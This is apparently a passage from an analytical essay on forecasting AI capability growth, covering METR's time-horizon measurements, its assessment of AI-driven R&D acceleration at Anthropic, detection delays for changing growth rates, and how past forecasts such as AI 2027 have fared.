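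The modellers reply that they have conceptual reasons for the shape. An AI that could do every task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. If AI ever gets that far, its horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The modellers also give some weight to slower curves.

This is a reasonable argument for including such curves, but it has the same weakness as the argument for a plateau. It implies that the trend will bend, but it doesn't show when, or why each doubling time should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 5%.

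### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

The claim that AI speeds up AI research is easier to check than the argument about long tasks, because developers can measure how much faster they work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Research also requires ideas, experiments and judgement, so research overall has sped up by less.

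Kwa (2026) estimates from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, gives a lower estimate of about 1.6x for the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic, up from 1.4x at the start of 2026.

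More capable AI can speed up research, which in turn makes AI more capable, but this loop doesn't necessarily keep progress accelerating. Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, shows that the outcome depends on the strength of each step in the loop. Economists measure this strength with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. For example, suppose that 1% more capability raises research speed by 0.8%, and that 1% more research speed raises capability by 0.75%. The product of these elasticities is 0.6, so a 10% gain in capability leads to a further 6%, then 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before.

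Wu's rough calculation with existing data suggests that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Wu also allows that AI systems may improve more at the benchmarks used in AI research than at other valuable work. In that case, a research index could accelerate while broader capability did not.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI progress is still speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Over 11 weeks, a small team examined internal data on training, staffing, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

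The main result is that Anthropic's models' scores on the AECI, the company's own version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic now improves its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

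The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x across analyses, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from other companies. The statistical interval around 1.9x doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of analysis.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR estimated a higher acceleration than the 1.7x in the technical report for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased internal models. These models gave METR data that outside forecasters lack, but they also come at the end of the record, where a few unusually good results can change a recent slope a lot.

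METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI assistance accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and would alone have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

Employees reported much larger gains. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and a company speeds up less than its individual employees do, for instance when everyone is waiting for the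 same experiments.

Outsiders can't check much of the study because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Members of METR's team also disagreed with each other about the evidence.

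Even so, the study should count for more than a company's own claims. METR drew its conclusions independently, and thezvi notes that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI researcher whose August 2025 doubling-time estimates were tested above, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### An unusually slow baseline

The 1.9x acceleration is measured against an earlier period, so it could come from slow progress then rather than fast progress later. METR says growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate were 25% higher than the one measured for that period, the acceleration would fall from 1.9x to 1.5x. According to the news agency AP, METR also considered that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, and that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade.

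Anthropic's policy sets a stricter comparison. It defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Just before METR's report came out, Anthropic told investors that it might be about to meet this definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's evidence as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

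### Catching up and spending

Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders by copying known methods, but only until it catches up. This would explain why the estimate falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes the same ambiguity in revenue. The combined revenue of the frontier companies he tracks, which exclude Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annualised 8x in 2026. But OpenAI has grown 3x to 4x a year and Anthropic about 10x. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5x a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10x. Their combined revenue grows 4.1x in the first year, 4.9x in the second and 6.4x in the third, although neither company has accelerated. Future growth depends on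 whether the faster company can keep up its pace once it can no longer take customers from the other.

Catching up can't explain all of the faster progress. Anthropic's models set METR's time-horizon record in November 2025 and again in February 2026, so the company was at or near the front for most of the period since October 2025. It could still have caught up in a few weak areas, but it had no clear overall leader to copy.

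Another explanation is Anthropic's spending on compute. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, a post whose author works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics attribute Anthropic's gains to this spending, which they say is growing even faster than its capabilities. Fast-growing spending can explain fast progress, but progress speeds up only if some input grows faster than before or becomes more productive. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The remaining possible causes are the compute for experiments, the number of researchers and the cost of running AI agents.

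The last of these makes it hard to separate the effect of spending from that of AI assistance. If Anthropic pays for many more copies of Claude to write code and run experiments, the resulting progress comes from both. This matters for a forecast because a speed-up that requires ever more agents will slow when the budget stops growing, while one that comes from better agents may not. METR had data on staffing and spending on agents, but the public version of its report lacks the detail needed to separate the two effects.

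METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### What each view predicts for the next year

The table turns the four views into forecasts for one year ahead. All start from METR's current doubling time of 129 days and the ECI trend of 14 points a year. The last column assumes that ECI points keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of the time horizon, which nobody has established, so its figures are rough.

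| View | Assumption | Growth of the time horizon | Rise in the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate continues | Doubling every 129 days | 7.1x | 14 points |
| Rate falls back | Doubling every 196.5 days | 3.6x | 9 points |
| Rate keeps rising, slowly | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 8.9x | 16 points |
| Rate keeps rising, fast | Growth rate doubles during the year | 17x | 20 points |
| S-curve | Inflection point is now | Just under 2x | 5 points |

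The fast version of the third view assumes that what METR found at Anthropic applies to the whole frontier and that the rate doubles again. Some forecasts go much further. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's automation data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year.

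A slow rise in the growth rate would be almost impossible to detect. After a year, it would differ from a constant rate by 2 ECI points, which is less than the current gap between Epoch AI's and OpenAI's estimates of the trend. A fall to 9 points or a rise to 20 would be much easier to see, if it appeared across several companies and did not come from one large release near the end of the year.

The time horizon will probably be less useful for this test, because most of the forecasts exceed the 16-hour limit of METR's original tasks. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, even the slower of the two established trends gives 43 hours after a year. The S-curve forecast stays just under 24 hours. METR's longer tasks may help, but only if METR also tests older models on them.

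## Whether the lessons of error correction hold for AI

In the pandemic, forecasts that relied on recent data and corrected themselves after each miss did fairly well a week or two ahead, except near turning points. AI capability has also changed pace, so it seems natural to forecast it in the same way. That works only if four things are true of AI:

- Misses become visible quickly.
- A new growth rate lasts much longer than the time it takes to detect.
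- Forecasters can revise a forecast before people commit themselves to acting on it.
- The series being forecast measures what people want to know.

### How quickly a miss becomes visible

In March 2020, British cases were growing at a rate of about 0.20 a day. If that rate had suddenly halved, the gap between the old forecast and the data would have widened by 0.10 a day. If each daily count had a random error of 10%, the difference between two counts would have a standard error of 0.14. The gap would then have reached two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, within three days.

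AI forecasters have much less data. METR's January 2026 estimates include 11 record-setting models, released between March 2023 and November 2025. That is about one every three months, whereas a daily case count would have produced almost a thousand observations over the same period.

Each measurement also has a large error. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a span of 2.1 doublings. A 95% interval is about 3.9 standard errors wide, so one standard error is 0.54 doublings.

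Now suppose a forecaster wants to know whether the time horizon is doubling every 89 days or every 196. The two forecasts move apart by 0.19 doublings a month. If the forecaster measures one model at the start and another at the end, and the errors are independent, the difference between the measurements has a standard error of 0.54 × √2, or 0.76 doublings. The gap reaches two standard errors after

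2 × 0.76 / 0.19 = 8 months

By then, the horizon would have doubled almost three times at the faster rate. The pandemic forecaster needed less than one doubling.

Even after eight months, random error would hide the difference about half the time. The forecaster would have to wait 11 months for an 80% chance of detecting it. Fitting a line through four evenly spaced models instead of two would shorten the eight-month wait only to 7.6 months.

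Errors that affect both measurements in a comparison partly cancel, which shortens the delay. METR tests models on largely the same tasks, so misjudging the length of a task is one such error. METR also ran five models twice on the same tasks with different testing software, and the two results for a model typically differed by 0.36 doublings. If this were the only error left in a comparison, the delay would be just under four months.

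The table gives the delay for each pair of METR's January doubling times, first with independent errors and then with only the differences between repeated runs.

| Doubling times to tell apart | Independent errors | Run-to-run differences only |
|---|---|---|
| 89 and 196 days | 8 months | 4 months |
| 89 and 131 days | 14 months | 7 months |
| 131 and 196 days | 19 months | 9 months |

These delays probably explain why experts disagreed for so long about whether growth had sped up in 2024. In *Straight lines on graphs*, joelbkr, who works at METR, counts only about 20 effective data points in METR's record, too few to reliably tell a break from noise. He lists luck as one possible reason for the apparent speed-up, though it becomes less plausible as data accumulate. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) similarly says the jump at Claude Opus 4.6 might have been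 real or a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

Slow feedback is a reason to make small corrections. Suppose that METR measures one record-setting model each quarter, with independent errors of 0.54 doublings. A forecaster who always extends the growth between the last two models gets a rate with a standard error of 0.76 doublings a quarter. That error is larger than the difference between doubling times of 89 and 196 days, which is 0.57 doublings a quarter. Exponential smoothing with b = 0.3 cuts the standard error to 0.17 and, when growth changes, still closes about three quarters of the gap between the old and new rates within a year.

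### Whether a new rate lasts long enough

Suppose growth speeds up for L months and then returns to its old rate, and a forecaster needs D months to notice each change. A forecaster who ignores the speed-up uses the wrong rate for L months, while one who switches uses the wrong rate for D months at the start and another D months after the old rate returns. Switching helps only if L is more than twice D. With a delay of eight months, the new rate has to last longer than 16 months. Small corrections shorten this minimum somewhat, because they bring some benefit before the forecaster is sure.

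Pandemic waves usually passed this test, since they lasted for weeks and forecasters could detect a large change in days. The main changes in AI seem to pass it too. Training compute grew more slowly for years after about 2018, and time horizons have grown faster since early 2024.

The doubling time of AI time horizons may have shortened gradually, though. Ryan Greenblatt's August 2025 estimates put it at 185 days for 2024, between the historical 210 days and the 135 days of 2025. An error-correcting forecast lags behind such a drift for as long as it continues.

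Anthropic's recent acceleration is a harder case. METR dates it from October 2025 but published its study in November 2026, so outside forecasters got the best evidence about a year late. Estimates of its size were also still changing, and according to thezvi had risen from at least 1.5x to 1.9x within six weeks. If the acceleration ends soon, forecasters who adopted the new rate in November will have done so shortly before it stopped applying.

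### Decisions that can't wait for a correction

A forecaster who publishes every week can tolerate using the wrong rate for a while. The table shows how much forecasts of the time horizon differ between METR's fastest and slowest rates.

| Lead time | Growth at 196.5 days per doubling | Growth at 88.6 days per doubling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.02x | 1.06x | 1.03 |
| 3 months | 1.4x | 2.0x | 1.5 |
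| 1 year | 3.6x | 17x | 4.8 |
| 2 years | 13x | 302x | 23 |

A large data centre takes about two years to build, and a law can take as long to pass and come into force. An investor can revise the forecast every month during that time but can't easily undo the construction. For such decisions, having a good reason to expect the present rate to last matters more than how fast the forecast reacts. Decision-makers can reduce the problem by committing in stages, for example by building half the site first, or by writing a law whose duties begin when a measurement crosses a threshold instead of on a fixed date.

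They also have to consider whether a forecast that is too low costs as much as one that is too high. Suppose that each doubling by which the forecast is too low costs u, and each doubling by which it is too high costs v. The expected cost is lowest if the planner prepares for a level that capability has the following chance of exceeding:

chance of exceeding the planned level = v / (u + v)

If planning too low is as bad as planning too high by the same amount, the planner should choose the median forecast. If planning too low is three times as bad, the planner should choose the level with a 25% chance of being exceeded. When the forecast error, measured in doublings, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling, that level is 1.6 times the median.

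Whether it is worse to forecast too high or too low depends on who is planning. For a company that builds data centres, a forecast that is too high leaves expensive chips idle. For people preparing for dangerous AI systems, a forecast that is too low may be far worse. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who sees a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people. This is an outlying view even within the AI safety community, where most members expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. But someone who thinks it has even a small chance of being right has a reason to prepare early.

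thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, argues that a plan should neither depend on having more time than 2027 nor fall apart if the crucial events come later. That seems sensible when the forecasts are this far apart. It is also a reason for forecasters to publish honest ranges and leave the safety margin to the people who bear the costs. If a forecaster quietly raises the median to be safe and the planner then adds a margin as well, they count the same risk twice.

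### Success on OpenAI's research tasks

Error correction makes a forecast track its series, but METR's benchmark may not reflect how well AI does real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the benchmark's tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and place few limits on resources, and that the sample of people METR timed was small and unrepresentative. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* adds that 50% success on software tasks gives no information about reliable performance. These criticisms concern the level of the time horizon more than its growth rate.

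Data from inside AI companies offer a more direct test. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with uncertain outcomes and sorted the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

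OpenAI's November update covers March to October. In that period, success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled, as described earlier, and success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

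The success rates for the two task lengths are enough for a rough estimate of the time horizon on this work. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness. If each group of tasks is placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), solving for both gives the following values.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
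| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold. Assuming a curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's in both months would give an almost sixfold rise. The 80% horizon grew much more slowly than the 50% horizon because the curve became shallower. Agents improved most on longer tasks and remained unreliable on short ones.

The 80% values are sensitive to small changes in the data because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If success on the longer tasks in March had been 13.5% instead of 13%, the March value would drop to 11 minutes and the doubling time would drop from 19 months to 11. Still, the two rows show that a forecaster can get very different growth rates from the same agents, tasks and months by choosing a different success rate.

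### Naam's case against the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate both how capable AI is and how fast it is improving. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjustments, and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

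Naam compares these figures with what the ECI would predict. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubles roughly every five ECI points. This relationship predicts a horizon of about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times its figure, and about six hours for Google, 41 times its figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend suggest.

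Only part of the gap in level comes from the ECI conversion. Naam gives METR's measured 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview as four hours, which is 15 times OpenAI's figure. Naam accepts that part of the gap was to be expected, because specialists who know the code may be up to ten times faster than the people whose work METR times. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves a 3.3-fold gap, or about seven months of growth at METR's current doubling time of 129 days. Without that adjustment, the gap is 21 months.

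A constant gap therefore delays a forecast milestone without changing the growth rate. Naam acknowledges that exponential growth quickly makes up even large differences in level, so his case against the forecasts depends mostly on the slower growth, for which the evidence is thinner. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show growth. OpenAI's comparison covers four months, and its 80% horizon is sensitive to small changes in the data.

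The mix of tasks researchers delegate may also have changed. Success rates understate progress if researchers delegate harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to delegate the tasks agents are good at. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. A benchmark with a fixed set of tasks avoids this problem.

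Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure upward to allow for failures that weren't the agent's fault, such as those caused by ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. This works against his argument, so he can't have done it to exaggerate the gap. But the right size of the adjustment is uncertain, and it matters because the threshold is 80%. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. An 80% horizon on real work therefore depends partly on how clearly people make their requests.

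Some evidence also suggests that growth rates are similar even where levels differ. joelbkr points to METR's comparison of different kinds of task, in which models were much worse at using a computer visually but improved at a strikingly similar rate. He starts by assuming that this holds for writing quality and research judgement too, though he doesn't believe it is literally true. He also suspects that METR's tasks have come to resemble the ones developers train on, in which case progress on a more representative set would be slower.

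The time-horizon scale may distort the growth rate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, and that difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

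If AI ability improved steadily, measured horizons would grow quickly through the flat part of the scale and then appear to slow down. The best models went through that part between GPT-4 in 2023 and the first reasoning models in late 2024, so it may have exaggerated measured growth in that period. It can't explain the fast growth since then, when horizons were already above 30 minutes. An error-correcting forecast would adjust to such a distortion and make smaller errors after a few quarters, but that wouldn't mean it had become better at forecasting AI ability.

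Naam's evidence should therefore lower forecasts of what AI can do on real research tasks today. It is too early to say that the forecast growth rate should also be lower. The best way to find out is for companies to keep publishing monthly success rates with the same definitions. That would also shorten the detection delay, because forecasters would no longer have to wait for record-setting models.

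### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Some tasks have no useful trend to correct. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation often works for tasks that AI already does with some competence, but fails for those it can barely do. He cites a 2016 table of important AI capabilities by the researcher Andrew Ng. The table included neither programming nor answering questions, so extending its trends could not have forecast either one.

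For such tasks, Erdil proposes reasoning from the human brain. He estimates that a lifetime of learning takes about 1e24 operations, which AI training already exceeds, so he concludes that AI lacks a good enough learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 1e45 operations. Suppose AI developers have used up to 1e30 so far, and the total needed is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between 1e30 and 1e45. Raising their total a thousandfold by 2030 would then cover three of the 15 remaining orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by that date. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then adds an unspecified amount because AI can divide its computing power more flexibly than evolution did.

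The calculation gives forecasters a starting point when they have no other, but the answer comes largely from the assumption of equal probability. Forecasters also can't use errors to correct the estimate, since failing to find the algorithm in a given year would barely change it. Error correction is more useful for the narrower question of how fast AI is improving at work it already does.

### How AI forecasts have been scored

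The scenario *AI 2027* shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy depends on the measure. In August 2025, just after GPT-5's release, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared the scenario with the latest results. The best model scored about 75% on SWE-bench, a test of software repairs, while the scenario had forecast 85% by the end of the month. GPT-5's 80% time horizon was 25 minutes, while the scenario's curve reached four hours by the end of the year. One commenter called this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how a model would improve on GPT-5 eightfold by then.

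No model reached four hours by December, but by Naam's figures Claude Mythos Preview did in early 2026. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast that looked badly wrong in August was probably off by only a few months.

By November 2026, Naam had written that the original scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100, while thezvi had written that METR's findings at Anthropic put AI research several months ahead of the scenario. The two claims are compatible because Naam judged the scenario by the length of the tasks that AI completes, and thezvi judged it by how much faster research was going. But a forecaster who chose the measure afterwards could defend almost any verdict on the scenario.

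Greenblatt lowered his expectations of AI progress after they proved too high, and a later forecast of his was too low. He had seen reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than in the past. He later expected a research speed-up in 2026 well below what METR found at Anthropic. The August correction was reasonable given the data, and it's unclear how much it influenced the later forecast.

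The forecast that Cotra made in January and soon called too conservative is harder to score. For the end of 2026, she gave a median of 24 hours and a range of 15 to 40, with a 20% chance of a result below the range and a 20% chance of one above it. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, 17.4 hours, is still below her median. She may well be right that the forecast was too low, since the year isn't over and METR can't measure the strongest models reliably. Because of that measurement problem, METR's original tasks may never settle the question.

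The largest recent revisions came after METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all". thezvi agrees with the direction of the revisions but warns that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance that AI can fully automate its own research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks that anyone who changed their mind because of this report should have done so months earlier, when the companies were already describing the speed-up.

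Anthropic's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how much the report should have changed people's forecasts. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said the report "is missing too much", and Cotra herself wants far more and better evidence. Forecasters therefore have good reason to raise their estimate of the growth rate a little and wait for data from other companies before raising it further.

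### What still works with slow feedback

Re-anchoring is useful for AI, but it works better with more than one model. The starting level matters a great deal, as the compute forecasts that started from AlphaGo Zero showed. A forecaster can project the last three record-setting models to the same date and average them on a logarithmic scale. If the models' errors are independent, this cuts the standard error of the starting level from 0.54 to 0.31 doublings. It also limits how far one surprising release can move the forecast.

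If it will take a year or more of data to distinguish between two growth rates, a single forecast leaves out the main uncertainty. A forecaster can publish a forecast for each rate, along with the rate's probability and the reason for it.

Recent growth is the better guide to the next few months, but the long-run rate deserves more weight further ahead. In the table, growth starts at a doubling time of 129 days and moves back toward 196.5 days, with the difference shrinking by a fifth each quarter.

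| Lead time | Long-run rate | Blend | Recent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 1.6x | 1.6x |
| 1 year | 3.6x | 5.4x | 7.1x |
| 3 years | 48x | 89x | 361x |

This blend amounts to assuming a one-in-five chance each quarter that growth permanently returns to its old rate. If the chance is one in ten, the three-year figure rises from 89x to 142x. The forecaster still has to judge how long the faster rate will last, but readers can see that judgement and disagree with it.

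*A forecaster should state in advance what would change the rate.* For example, the rule might be to raise it if a new model's horizon is more than two standard errors above the forecast. If the old and new measurements have independent standard errors of 0.54 doublings each, the threshold is 2.9 times the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.7 times the forecast from a 131-day doubling time, so it would not have triggered a change. Even if the rate is right, checking four models a year gives about a 9% chance of at least one false alarm, so it makes sense to require a second model from another company to pass the threshold too. The rule should also name the measure, the set of tasks and the success rate.
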